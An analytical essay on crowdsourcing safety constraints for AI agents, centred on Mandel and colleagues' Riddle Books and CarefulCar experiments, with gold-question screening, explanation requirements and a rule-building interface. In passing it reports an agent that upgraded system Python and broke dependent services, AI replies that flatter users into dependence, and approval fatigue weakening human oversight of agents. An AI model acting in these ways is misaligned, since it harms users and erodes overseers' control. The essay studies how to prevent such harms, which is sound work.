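Questions 7 and 8 have no agreed answer because ice makes the outcome random. Read literally, the long-term definition permits both moves because it forbids an action only if every possible future ends in harm. It would even permit a move with a 99% chance of a crash. Mandel and colleagues say they used absolute terms for clarity and that people probably apply a looser definition. A workable definition needs a limit, ε, on the chance of harm. C(s, a) would then be true if and only if the chance of harm after a, given the best later choices, is at most ε. The CarefulCar question did not state a limit, so each worker had to choose one.

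In question 7, the car slides onto a single patch next to a roadblock and has a 25% chance of leaving in each direction. Between 61% and 75% of workers refused the move.

The risk in question 8 is much smaller. The car enters a column of four ice patches joined by one-way roads, with a roadblock at the far end, and it crashes only if every patch sends it straight on. Mandel and colleagues report a 1.2% chance of this, which matches three equally likely exits per patch, or (1/3)⁴ = 1/81. Four exits would give (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%. Judging from the layout, there are probably only three because the car cannot leave a patch by the one-way road it arrived on.

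The bonus rule makes it possible to work out what a worker who cared only about money should have done. If a move is safe with probability p, marking it safe earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 5 = 6p − 5 cents,

which is positive only when p is greater than 5/6, or about 83%. At 75%, the move in question 7 loses half a cent on average, so refusing it makes sense. The move in question 8 is safe with a probability of about 98.8% and earns about 0.9 cents on average. Even so, 62% of the workers in the own-bonus condition refused it.

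Some workers may not have calculated how small the risk was, which takes several steps. Others may have assumed that any chance of a crash made a move "truly unsafe" under the bonus rule, so that approving it would certainly cost them 5 cents. The risk in question 8 was about a twentieth of that in question 7, yet approval rose by only 7 to 14 percentage points, which suggests that many workers were reacting more to the presence of risk than to its size.

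Mandel and colleagues call this caution wise, but that depends on the agent. A car that repeated the move in question 8 would be more likely than not to have crashed after 56 attempts, so a 1.2% risk is intolerable for an everyday manoeuvre. Refusing to give a hint that has a 1.2% chance of confusing a child seems excessive, particularly if the hint helps most other children. A project that knows the odds should state them and say what level of risk it accepts. When it doesn't know them, as is often the case, a cautious crowd is safer, though the agent will be more restricted.

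People may also take fewer risks with their own money. On question 7, 25% of the own-bonus workers approved the move, compared with 39% of those whose answers supposedly affected someone else's bonus (p = 0.04). The difference from the fictitious-car condition was not significant (p = 0.37). Mandel and colleagues describe the effect as fairly mild and did not build on it.

### What the wording makes people look at

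Researchers outside Mandel's group have found a similar tendency to look ahead. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game in which a van loses money for each step, earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. The workers then compared pairs of short paths and chose the one they preferred. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 workers.

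Much research on learning from human preferences assumes that people add up the rewards within each path and choose the larger total. Under this assumption, a car hurtling towards a brick wall looks better than one that has just escaped a crash with a scrape, because the first car hasn't hit anything yet. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a path by its regret instead. When chance plays no part,

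regret = V(start) − (rewards along the path + V(end)),

where V is the most that a perfect driver could still earn from that point. Suppose each step costs $1 and a perfect driver could earn $40 from the start. Two steps towards the goal cost $2 and leave $42 to be earned, so the regret is 40 − (−2 + 42) = 0. Two steps away from it also cost $2 but leave only $38, so the regret is 4. The totals within the two paths are equal, and only regret tells them apart.

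The workers' choices fitted regret better. Even when the difference between the totals was held constant, workers tended to prefer the path that left the van better placed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The correlation was moderate, and preferring one path to another is not the same as permitting an action, but the result supports the finding from CarefulCar that people consider where an action leads as well as its immediate effects.

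A follow-up suggests that question wording can weaken this habit. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) gave three groups of nine people the same delivery game with different questions. Compared with asking which path people preferred, asking which had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly but significantly towards the totals within the path. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already thinking that way.

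Training had a stronger effect. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught groups of ten people to calculate either the totals or the regret, both groups followed the method they had learned. But in a new game, only the people taught to add up totals still showed a significant shift. Those taught to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect the calculation tired them.

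This is a reason for someone writing a constraint task to avoid long lessons in how to look ahead, and phrases such as "what happens if the agent does this?", which could draw attention to the next moment. A sentence saying that later consequences count is probably enough, but the task writer should test its effect in a pilot. In a version of the delivery game with an element of chance, a question that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed to shift people towards one way of judging significantly shifted them towards another.

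### Whether single actions are enough

Mandel and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are both inclined and able to make sound long-term judgements, so a project can ask them about single actions. The evidence that workers are inclined to look ahead is good, but the evidence that they can do it well covers only short chains of events, in a game whose whole map was visible and whose rules they had just practised. Mandel and colleagues warn that large state spaces and distant consequences might be harder. Their Riddle Books experiments don't show whether workers can handle these, because judging a hint takes little prediction.

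*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer-operating agent that had to get a software project running and upgraded Python in the computer's base environment. The project would then work, but package managers and other services that relied on the old version would break, and repairing them might require reinstalling the system. Chen and colleagues argue that a check on only the current state and action would probably allow the upgrade.

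That objection applies more to considering only immediate harm than to judging actions one at a time. *SafePred* also examines one proposed action at a time. A language model predicts the action's direct effect and, separately, its effect on the rest of the task, and the system requests another action from the agent if either prediction breaks a safety policy. Chen and colleagues avoid simulating many steps ahead because they consider such simulations unreliable. They report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks, but they class all the attacks in one of them as short-term risks, so the figure is weak evidence of foresight.

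In the Python case, few crowd workers would know which services depend on the computer's version of Python, whereas anyone can see a roadblock at the end of a road. Asking workers to think further ahead would not help. The project would have to recruit people who know the system, or show workers the likely consequences along with the action.

Even a well-informed worker who judges actions one at a time will miss some harms. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) describes harms to a person's emotional life that arise only through repeated contact with an AI system, such as over-dependence on it or less willingness to resolve conflicts with other people. One flattering reply does not make these harms inevitable, so it is allowed under the long-term reading, and so is the next one for the same reason. A constraint can account for the accumulated effect only if the state includes the history, as it does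 in the language-model agents that Ma and colleagues study. A worker judging a flattering reply that follows two hundred others then has to read enough of them to notice the pattern.

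## Asking workers to judge one action at a time

The simplest way to collect judgements of single actions is what Mandel and colleagues call a case-by-case interface. It shows a worker one state and one action, with "Yes" and "No" buttons. In Riddle Books, the story and a child's diagram fill most of the screen and look almost exactly as they do in the game. The worker reads a hint, decides whether it applies to that diagram, and goes on to the next pair. A worker's first HIT starts with a three-question tutorial that explains why each answer was right or wrong, followed by six ordinary questions.

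Workers know this format from easier jobs, such as saying whether a photograph contains a dog. Here, though, choosing between the two buttons requires a hard comparison of the hint with both the story and the diagram. Mandel and colleagues think the simple answer format may have led workers to underestimate the effort. A worker can also press a button without any effort, and the answer will look the same as a careful one.

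In the most basic version of the task, only 27% of the hints that workers approved fit the diagram.

Part of the explanation is that a random hint seldom fits a random diagram. Let p be the share of pairs that really are safe, r the recall, and f the share of harmful pairs that workers approve by mistake. Then

precision = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 20 out of 100 pairs are safe, and workers judge 80% of the safe pairs and 80% of the harmful ones correctly. They would approve 16 of the 20 safe pairs and 16 of the 80 harmful ones, so precision would be only 50%.

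A worker who presses buttons at random approves safe and harmful pairs equally often, so r = f and precision equals p. Nobody measured p in Riddle Books, but in a later experiment one group of workers correctly approved about 15% of the pairs they saw, so p was probably at least that high. If p was around 20%, a precision of 27% is only a little better than guessing.

The designer of a machine-learning classifier can raise its precision by requiring a higher score before it labels a pair safe. Mandel and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to make the same adjustment with people. The people running a project can discard the answers of workers who say "yes" too easily, or design the task to make workers more cautious about saying it.

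### Questions with known answers

Projects usually identify careless workers with gold questions, to which they already know the answers. They mix these in with the ordinary questions and throw out the work of anyone who gets them wrong. Experts normally have to label many gold questions, some "yes" and some "no".

An educator wrote each hint in Riddle Books for a particular diagram, so pairing a hint with its diagram gives a question whose correct answer is "yes" without extra labelling. Mandel and colleagues use the plainest version of the task as their baseline, and it includes one such question in each HIT. They exclude the answers of any worker who says "no" to it, but this check doesn't catch workers who approve everything.

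To catch the lenient workers, a project needs questions whose correct answer is "no". Mandel and colleagues tried two designs in which an expert supplies these questions. In *tutorial overload*, five of the six questions in a worker's first HIT become extra tutorial questions, each with a short explanation. In the experiment, the answer was "yes" for three of these and "no" for two. In *gold overload*, five of the six questions in the first HIT are gold questions.

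Both designs are expensive. The project pays $0.93 for a first HIT that contains only one question it needs answered. The expert's "no" questions are also the same for every worker, so workers can memorise them. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) note in *MicroTalk* that scammers build bots with databases of known gold questions. For some actions, an expert may also search for a long time before finding a single "no". Mandel and colleagues mention the brake of a car, which is safe to use almost everywhere.

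Their own solution is *fake gold*, a made-up action that is wrong in every state. For text actions, they suggest a message that starts "Keep up the good work!" and tells the worker how many questions remain in the HIT. A tutor should never say that to a child who is stuck on a diagram. For advertisements, the fake could be a picture that congratulates the worker. The praise is a deliberate distraction, since a worker who is skimming may mistake it for a note from the researchers and press "Yes".

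Experts don't need to label fake gold, because the answer is "no" whichever state the software pairs with the message. Workers would also find it hard to pass by memorising the answers to earlier pairs, because the message appears with a different state each time.

Fake gold shows that someone is reading the hints, and Mandel and colleagues call it a basic "attention check". Elsewhere they describe it as a good test of whether workers consider both the state and the action, which seems too generous. A worker can reject the message without looking at the diagram, and one who has spotted the trick can recognise the wording next time.

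Even so, the fake question works well alongside the real gold question. If each HIT contains one of each, a worker who always answers "yes" fails the fake question and a worker who always answers "no" fails the real one. A worker who guesses at random passes both in one HIT out of four, and has about a one in a thousand chance of doing so in five HITs in a row. Because two of the seven questions in a normal HIT would then produce no new data, judging all 54,000 pairs once would take 10,800 HITs and cost about $10,000, up from $7,200.

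Fake gold also helps when people disagree about what is safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers judging whether 125 actions by AI agents were risky agreed with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, two reviewers agreed on about 76% of the actions. An ordinary gold question about one of the disputed actions would exclude people for holding a minority view. Fake gold avoids this because nobody who thought about it would favour showing a child the message about HITs.

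### More training did not help

In their first experiment, Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 68 workers to one of the four versions. The workers completed 111 HITs. The table counts only answers that passed screening.

| Version | "Yes" answers | Workers who gave them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37 | 5 | 27% |
| Tutorial overload | 28 | 6 | 25% |
| Gold overload | 6 | 3 | about 50% |
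| Fake gold | 9 | 6 | 61% |

The figure for gold overload is an estimate. Mandel and colleagues report no significant difference between it and fake gold (p = 0.62), which fits three correct answers out of six. No whole number of correct answers out of nine gives the 61% for fake gold. The p-values reported for its comparisons with the baseline (p = 0.047) and tutorial overload (p = 0.042) fit six out of nine, or 67%. With one fewer correct answer, the difference from the baseline would not have been significant.

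Mandel and colleagues expected tutorial overload, which gave workers eight tutorial questions instead of the baseline's three, to raise precision, but these workers did no better. The researchers suggest that so many questions with ready answers may have made the whole task look like practice, so workers saw little reason to try hard. They also suggest that some people on Mechanical Turk may be impossible to train for this task because they lack the time, the motivation or a quiet place to work.

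The experiment's design suggests a third explanation. The extra tutorial questions taught workers but excluded no one, so people who pressed "Yes" regardless stayed in the data, as they did in the baseline. Careless workers produce so many of the approvals that precision could have stayed low even if the better tutorial improved every conscientious worker. The average number of "yes" answers per worker in the table is consistent with this. It was 7.4 in the baseline, 4.7 in the tutorial version and 1.5 with fake gold.

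Good training might therefore help once a project has removed the careless workers. The experiment did not test this, because no version combined extra tutorial questions with fake gold.

Fake gold did less well in later experiments. Its precision was 30% in the second and 24% in the fourth, although the task had hardly changed. Mandel and colleagues suspect that bots caused the last drop. Neither experiment included the original baseline, which might have fallen too, so it is unclear how much fake gold improves precision. Adding it takes so little effort that it is still worth including, but a project can't rely on reaching 61% precision.

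### Slowing workers down

A worker who passes the gold questions may still rush through the ordinary ones. Mandel and colleagues next tried designs meant to make people think, all of which included fake gold.

One was *continuity*, which keeps the same state on the screen for the whole HIT and changes only the action. The worker only has to understand the story and diagram once, and highlighting shows that the hint has changed. Earlier research found that people do better work on a series of related tasks than on unrelated ones.

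Another design put a large "Skip" button between "Yes" and "No", with a note that skipping carried no penalty. The button was meant to make workers stop and ask themselves whether they were sure. The software replaces a skipped question with another of the same type, so workers can't use the button to avoid the gold questions.

The remaining two designs require workers to explain their answers. In the *two-sided* version, a text box appears after either answer, and the worker must give a reason before going on. Text and arrows also remind workers that they can still switch answers. In the *one-sided* version, the box appears only after "Yes", and a worker who presses "No" goes straight to the next question.

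The software checks each explanation in two ways. It must have at least eight words, and it must reach a fifth-grade reading level on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which estimates the school grade a reader needs from the length of the words and sentences:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

These checks stop people from typing "good" or a row of random letters, but they are poor tests of reasoning. "This hint definitely applies to the current diagram" has eight words and scores 9.7, so it passes without giving a reason. "The child has no block for the 4 grapes yet" is a good reason, but it scores only 0.1 because every word has one syllable, so the software would reject it.

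The explanation requirement and the reading-level check both come from Drapeau and colleagues, who asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a sentence showed that a certain person had lived in a certain place. Workers who only answered were right 59% of the time. Those who also had to justify their answer, whether yes or no, were right 66% of the time. Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that this was because different sorts of people finished the longer task.

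The reading level of workers' explanations did help identify those who responded sensibly to other people's counter-arguments. Workers who usually wrote more complex explanations were no more accurate than the rest before they saw an opposing argument, but afterwards their accuracy rose to 78%, compared with 71% for all workers. Workers in Riddle Books never see an opposing argument, so this evidence gives little support for the reading-level check there. A project that copies the design could keep the minimum length and replace the reading-level check with a requirement to mention something in the diagram.

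In the second experiment, 127 participants completed 263 HITs, and in the third, 92 participants completed 152. Every version included fake gold.

| Experiment | Added to fake gold | "Yes" answers | Workers who gave them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | 23 | 14 | 30% |
| 2 | Continuity | 26 | 15 | 30% to 65% |
| 2 | Skip button | 33 | 13 | 30% to 65% |
| 2 | One-sided explanation | 15 | 9 | 87% |
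| 3 | One-sided explanation | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| 3 | Two-sided explanation | 37 | 17 | 45% |

Mandel and colleagues state only that precision for continuity and the skip button appeared to be higher than with fake gold alone, and that no version without one-sided explanation had precision above 65% in any experiment. The skip button produced the most "yes" answers in the second experiment, so the option to skip did not make workers sparing with their approval.

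With one-sided explanation, 13 of 15 answers were correct, compared with 7 of 23 with fake gold alone (p < 0.01). These samples are small, but the precision of one-sided explanation was again above 70% in the third experiment, which was run separately.

It is less certain that one-sided explanation is more precise than two-sided explanation. The gap between 73% and 45% could be due to chance (p = 0.12), even when testing only for a difference in the expected direction. The difference in how often workers said "yes" is much clearer. They approved 10.3% of the pairs when only "yes" needed a reason, and 32.5% when both answers did (p < 0.001).

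### Putting the effort on the dangerous answer

Reflection alone doesn't explain why requiring explanations helped, because the two-sided version makes people reflect on every answer and still did worse. In that version, "yes" and "no" take the same effort, so a worker in a hurry has no reason to prefer either. In the one-sided version, workers have to write a sentence of at least eight words only when they answer "yes", so a tired or careless worker falls back on "no", which cannot hurt a child. Someone who was about to approve a hint on a vague impression has to find a reason for it, and may change the answer if they can't.

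The real gold question also becomes more useful. In the baseline, it catches few careless workers, because nothing discourages them from pressing "Yes". Once "No" is the easy answer, a person who presses it all the way through the HIT will get the real gold question wrong and drop out of the data. To pass, a worker has to recognise at least one good match and write a sentence about it. (A worker can now have a chatbot write the sentence, which removes much of the effort on which the design depends.)

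Doctors in an American primary care trial worked under a similar rule. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports the trial, which tested ways to discourage doctors from prescribing antibiotics for infections that antibiotics don't help. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, describes an alert that appears when a doctor orders an antibiotic for one of these infections. It asks for a written reason, which goes into the patient's record for colleagues to see. If the doctor leaves the box empty, a note in the record says that no justification was given. Doctors don't have to write anything if they cancel the order.

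The results for this rule are mixed. According to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, a small pilot found no effect, while the larger trial found that inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 percentage points more than it did without the rule. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar requirement for opioid painkillers in 48 clinics with 22,616 patients. Doctors who only saw a guideline gave opioids to 4.2% of patients, and those who also had to give a reason gave them to 3.6%. After adjustment for differences between clinics, the effect was not clear (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.18).

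Two features of the opioid trial may have weakened the rule. The researchers had planned for about 20% of patients to receive an opioid, but only 3.1% did overall, which left little room for improvement. The health systems also asked them not to put a note in the record when a doctor gave no reason, so leaving the box empty was less embarrassing. Anonymous crowd workers don't have their reputations at stake as doctors do. In Riddle Books, workers can't continue until they type a reason, and the effort of typing probably accounts for most of the requirement's effect.

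The medical evidence also suggests that people drop the habit once the requirement ends. ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that inappropriate prescribing increased after the antibiotic interventions stopped. A constraint project should therefore require a reason for every "yes", not only those in a worker's first HIT.

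People who use AI agents in 2026 often face the same two choices as the crowd workers, but for them refusing is the choice that takes more effort. When an agent asks for permission before an action, refusing stalls the user's own work, while approving takes one click. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users approve one prompt after another and stop paying close attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity named this as a core vulnerability in their replies to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued in its reply that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

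Asking those users for a written reason would make approval harder, but they might well switch the prompts off. A crowd worker has no such motive to approve, because they don't need the tutor to show a hint and get the same pay for either answer. This is an advantage of collecting judgements before the agent acts, from people who aren't waiting for it to finish a task.

### What the caution costs

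Workers who are slow to say "yes" also reject good hints. The third experiment gives a rough idea of how many. Eleven approvals at a rate of 10.3% imply about 107 answers in the one-sided version, and 37 approvals at 32.5% imply about 114 in the two-sided one. About 8 of the 11 approvals were correct, and about 17 of the 37. Each state in Riddle Books has about 100 hints to judge, so these rates translate into the following averages for a single state:

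| Version | Good hints allowed | Bad hints allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Two-sided explanation | 15 | 17.5 |

The software chose the pairs at random, so both groups should have seen about the same share of safe ones. One-sided explanation therefore cut recall roughly in half and wrong approvals to about a sixth, although the actual recall is unknown.

This trade-off is good for the tutor because an average of seven or eight good hints per state gives a learning system plenty to choose from. The Center's first trial had offered at most one in most states. Workers may still have approved no hints in some states, but that matters much less for a tutor than for a car in traffic.

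The remaining bad hints are a problem. Mandel and colleagues did not consider the constraints ready for an agent to use directly, and suggested that experts confirm the workers' approvals. One-sided explanation also reduces the experts' work. At the rates in the third experiment, an expert would read about 5,600 of the 54,000 pairs to find 4,000 good ones, compared with about 17,500 to find 8,000 under two-sided explanation.

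Sometimes wrongly forbidding an action does more harm than wrongly permitting it. Suppose a hospital wants to know when a monitoring agent may call a nurse. An unnecessary call wastes a few minutes, but if the constraint forbids a necessary one, a patient may die. Mandel and colleagues suggest reversing the design in such cases, so that workers must explain a "No" but not a "Yes". A careless worker then permits the call. The fake gold question becomes the more important screen, because it catches people who press "Yes" every time.

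Many projects will fall between these extremes. Mandel and colleagues regard the right design for them as an open question, but suggest that the software could decide at random whether to ask for a reason, with different probabilities for "Yes" and "No". With probabilities of 80% for "Yes" and 20% for "No", approving would take more effort than refusing on average, but the difference would be smaller than in the one-sided version. The software should make both random choices before the worker answers and keep to them. Otherwise, a worker who sees a text box could switch back and forth between the two answers until it went away.

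## Letting workers write general rules without programming

Collecting one verdict on each state-action pair in Riddle Books costs at least $7,200. Workers can instead write rules that each cover many pairs. Mandel and colleagues paid $3.62 for a HIT in which a worker wrote four rules, each describing the diagrams that suit one hint. At that price, about $0.91 per rule, writing one rule for each of the 100 hints costs about $91.

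This estimate is slightly low, because a worker's first HIT contains a tutorial and only three rules. A worker who completes the maximum of three HITs writes 11 rules for $10.86, or $0.99 each. Both totals also leave out Amazon's fees and any work the project has to discard. But even at $99, the rules cost about a seventieth as much as the verdicts. They also save time, because a worker needs about five and a half minutes to write a rule but would need about seven hours to judge the same hint against all 540 diagrams.

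With |S| states and |A| actions, a project needs either |S| × |A| verdicts or |A| rules, so rules save more work as the number of states grows. But workers who write rules have to anticipate diagrams they have never seen.

Mandel and colleagues made this easier by having each worker write about one hint at a time. Asking workers for a rule about which hints suit each diagram would have taken 540 rules, and each worker would have had to think about a hundred different hints. That approach would be even harder with advertisements, because few people could describe all the advertisements that suit a given customer, though most have some idea which customers a given advertisement suits.

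Writing each rule about one action also makes it easier to add new actions. Educators keep writing hints for Riddle Books, while the set of diagrams stays the same. Mandel and colleagues point out that a new hint then needs one new rule before the tutor can use it. If each rule covered a diagram instead, someone might have to revise all 540 rules.

### Building a rule from menus

The worker sees the hint at the top of the screen and can hover over a link to see the diagram an educator wrote it for. The start of a sentence, "The action applies to", appears below the hint, followed by a menu with the options "all states", "no states" and "a state if". Either of the first two completes the rule. Choosing "a state if" opens another menu, and the worker builds the rest of the sentence one menu at a time.

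Each condition in the sentence combines a predicate (a yes-or-no property) with an argument (the thing the property describes). Programmers usually put the predicate first, as in isOpen(doorSix), but English puts the argument first, as in "door six is open." The worker therefore picks the argument first, and the next menu lists only the predicates that can apply to it. This prevents nonsense such as a snowy door. Every predicate also appears in a negative form, so workers don't need a separate NOT.

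The Riddle Books version had eight predicates covering simple features of a diagram, such as whether the larger value is a bracket. A pop-up glossary explained the terms.

To test a rule, the worker presses "Show Examples". The software then displays one real diagram that the rule includes and one that it excludes, and the worker can ask for more. For example, a worker who has written a rule for a hint about drawing the total might see an included diagram that already shows the total. The worker can then see that the rule is missing a condition, which they might never have thought of otherwise.

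Examples are less likely to reveal rare mistakes. If a hint is wrong for 5% of the diagrams a rule includes, ten random examples have only a 40% chance of containing a diagram where the hint is wrong.

New workers start with a tutorial in which they write two rules and can press a "Get Help" button. The software checks whether the rule includes roughly the right number of diagrams for that hint and gives advice. Once the rule passes these checks, the worker sees an expert's rule with an explanation and must rebuild it.

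Mandel and colleagues use no separate gold questions after the tutorial, because each would take more than five minutes. Instead, they discard the work of anyone whose rule leaves out the diagram for which the educator wrote the hint. This catches random rules and some that are too narrow. But a worker who chooses "all states" every time will always include the right diagram, just as a worker who always pressed "Yes" passed the baseline screen for single verdicts. A project could catch such workers by adding a fake action, such as the message about finishing the HIT, for which "no states" is the only correct rule. This question would be expensive, at about 91 cents, but one careless rule can do far more damage than one careless verdict.

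### Two boxes in place of parentheses

Many rules need both AND and OR, and then the grouping matters. Mandel and colleagues give the example of a car that may take a road in either of two cases: the road is wet and the car has tyres that grip in the wet, or the road is snowy and the car has studded tyres. Read strictly from left to right, without parentheses, the rule becomes

((wet AND grip tyres) OR snowy) AND studded tyres,

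which demands studded tyres even on a wet road.

Parentheses can show how the ANDs and ORs in a rule are grouped, but they are hard for people who don't program. There are 5 ways to group four conditions in a fixed order and 429 ways to group eight. With this interface, the worker only occasionally has to choose between two boxes, one just inside the nearest closing parenthesis and one just outside it. When the worker puts the next AND or OR in one box, the other disappears and the software adds the new parentheses.

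| What the worker chooses | The rule so far |
|---|---|
| "wet" | wet |
| AND, then "grip tyres" | (wet AND grip tyres) |
| OR in the outer box, then "snowy" | ((wet AND grip tyres) OR snowy) |
| AND in the inner box, then "studded tyres" | ((wet AND grip tyres) OR (snowy AND studded tyres)) |

The worker doesn't choose a box for the first AND because there is nothing to group yet. In the next step, the outer box keeps "wet" and "grip tyres" together. In the last step, the inner box attaches "studded tyres" to "snowy" alone. Using the outer box there would produce the faulty left-to-right rule.

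Mandel and colleagues prove that this simple method can express any Boolean function of the predicates, meaning any rule that gives a yes or no for each combination of true and false predicates. One can write any such function by listing the combinations that get a "yes", joining the conditions within each combination with AND, and joining the combinations with OR. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, and each group of conditions joined by AND is a clause. For example, "exactly one of A and B" becomes (A AND not B) OR (not A AND B).

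The proof then only has to show that a worker can build any expression of this form. Once the rule has at least two conditions, three moves are enough:

- To add a second condition to a clause that has only one, put AND in the inner box. The new parentheses separate this clause from the ones before it.
- To add a third or later condition to a clause, put AND in the outer box, which keeps the clause's earlier conditions together.
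- To start a new clause, put OR in the outer box.

The moves work because each one leaves at most one of the current clause's closing parentheses to the right of the last condition. The outer box is just beyond that parenthesis, so an OR placed there can never split a clause. The ORs may end up nested, but this doesn't change the meaning.

The proof does not account for the interface's limit on rule length, and it covers only distinctions that the predicates can make. In Riddle Books, no predicate described the exact position of a bar in a diagram, so no rule could separate two diagrams that differed only in a bar's exact position. The proof also does not show that workers will choose the right box. The faulty tyre rule contains the same words in the same order as the correct one, and a hurried reader could easily miss the difference.

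### More permissions and more mistakes

In their fourth experiment, Mandel and colleagues spent almost the same amount on rules as on single verdicts and compared the results. The single-verdict task included fake gold. The first author judged a random sample of the permissions from each task. The last two rows of the table are estimates based on applying the precision in those samples to all the pairs marked safe.

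| | Rules | Single verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| HITs | 30 | 117 |
| Cost before fees | $108.60 | $108.81 |
| Workers whose permissions passed screening | 7 | 26 |
| Pairs marked safe | 1,246 | 269 |
| Permissions judged | 102 | 98 |
| Precision | 41% | 24% |
| Correct permissions (estimate) | 511 | 65 |
| Wrong permissions (estimate) | 735 | 204 |

For the same money, the rules produced 4.6 times as many permissions as the verdicts and about eight times as many correct ones. Mandel and colleagues describe this as an order of magnitude more, which overstates the first figure but is close for the second. The rules were also more accurate than the verdicts (p = 0.02), though the researchers had expected them to be about equally accurate.

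They do not mention that the rules also produced about 3.6 times as many wrong permissions. A worker who misjudges one pair adds one error to the constraint, while a worker who forgets a condition in a rule adds an error for every diagram the condition should have excluded. On average, each rule writer contributed about 105 wrong permissions, compared with about 8 for each worker who gave single verdicts.

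The rules are a better starting point if the project plans to revise them, with 1.4 wrong permissions for every correct one, compared with 3.2 for the verdicts. But if the tutor used both constraints without revision, the one built from rules would expose children to many more kinds of bad advice.

Errors in rules are easier to correct because they come in groups. Under the limit of three HITs, the seven workers could have written at most 77 rules, so each rule permitted at least 16 diagrams on average. An expert who spots a missing condition can fix all the resulting errors with one edit. Mandel and colleagues suggest, but did not build, software that would use single verdicts to propose such corrections. For example, if workers kept rejecting a hint for diagrams that already showed the total, the software could suggest excluding those diagrams from the hint's rule.

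The p-value overstates the evidence that rules are more precise, because the test treats the 102 judged permissions as independent. They came from only seven people, and permissions from the same rule tend to be right or wrong together. One unusually good or bad worker could have shifted the result considerably.

The workers also chose their own task, so the comparison was not randomised. People willing to spend 20 minutes on menus may be more careful than those who prefer yes-or-no questions. The bots that Mandel and colleagues suspected could probably also use a "Yes" button more easily than a series of menus. These differences between workers may explain part of the 17-point gap. They are less likely to explain the greater number of permissions, since even a carelessly written rule can cover hundreds of diagrams.

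The comparison also left out the best version of the single-verdict task, in which workers had to explain each "yes". In earlier experiments, that version reached 87% and 73% precision, compared with 41% for rules. Those experiments took place before the apparent rise in bots, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and no one has tested the two methods together. Requiring workers to justify each group of diagrams they include might improve rules too.

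### Baby products and a bereaved mother

Mandel and colleagues also designed a version of the interface for advertising on Facebook, where the mother of the stillborn baby kept seeing advertisements for pushchairs. She asked why the company had not used obvious signs, such as the many sad reactions to the post announcing her loss. In the constraint, the state is a user and their recent posts, and the action is showing a particular advertisement.

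One proposed rule permits a pushchair advertisement if the user is female and her recent posts have drawn few sad reactions. Most women who meet these conditions are not expecting a baby, so the rule is a poor guide to whom the advertiser should target. But the advertising system can learn from data who buys pushchairs, so the rule only has to keep the advertisement away from people it might hurt.

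The rule would sometimes fail to block the advertisement for a grieving mother. If she never posted about her loss, there would be no sad reactions to detect, and an announcement from six months ago may no longer count as recent. The rule would also block the advertisement for a pregnant woman whose friends were sad about her broken ankle, though this does little harm. Limiting the rule to women leaves out expectant fathers and protects no one. The rule is only a mock-up, and Mandel and colleagues did not test it on users. Its faults show how easily a condition can look sensible but be a poor measure of what it is meant to detect.

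No list of predicates could cover every advertisement on such a platform, but Mandel and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to. For a harmless advertisement, a worker can choose "all users" in a second, whereas judging users one at a time would take an enormous number of answers. If no available rule separates the safe cases from the harmful ones, the worker can choose "no users". The advertiser is unlikely to accept an advertisement that nobody sees, so the platform has a reason to examine it more closely. The platform can then collect verdicts on individual real users, ask the advertiser to change the advertisement, or have developers add the missing predicate.

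A project that uses this fallback has to change Riddle Books' screening, which discards workers whose rule leaves out the known safe state. A rule of "no states" always leaves it out, so the check would discard data from honest workers who recognised that the menus couldn't express the right rule, and might keep data from workers who guessed at a bad one. The software should treat "no states" as a request for single verdicts, and exclude workers only if they use it far more often than others do for the same actions.

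### Mistakes in writing and reading rules

People without programming experience already write rules for smart homes and phones. In trigger-action programming, a user links an event to a response, such as turning on the porch light when the front door opens. Safety constraints only limit an agent's actions rather than trigger them, but people face similar difficulties in writing both.

*InstructableCrowd* (2019) describes a system where crowd workers help phone users create such rules. It cites a 2015 study by Huang and Cakmak, in which some people using the rule service IFTTT made errors in their rules because they misunderstood how a sensor or device worked. The constraint interface carries the same risk. A worker who is unsure what "bracket" means in a diagram may write a logical rule about the wrong thing. The glossary and the examples may help, but Mandel and colleagues did not test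 either separately.

*Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) describes earlier research that sorted trigger-action bugs into errors of control logic, errors of timing and mistaken expectations about what a rule would do. Its own analysis of real bugs adds mistakes of form, such as values in the wrong format. Menus prevent mistakes of form, because a worker can't select an invalid phrase, but they do little to prevent the other kinds. Timing hardly matters to whether a hint suits a diagram, but it would matter for an agent whose permission to act depended on its earlier actions.

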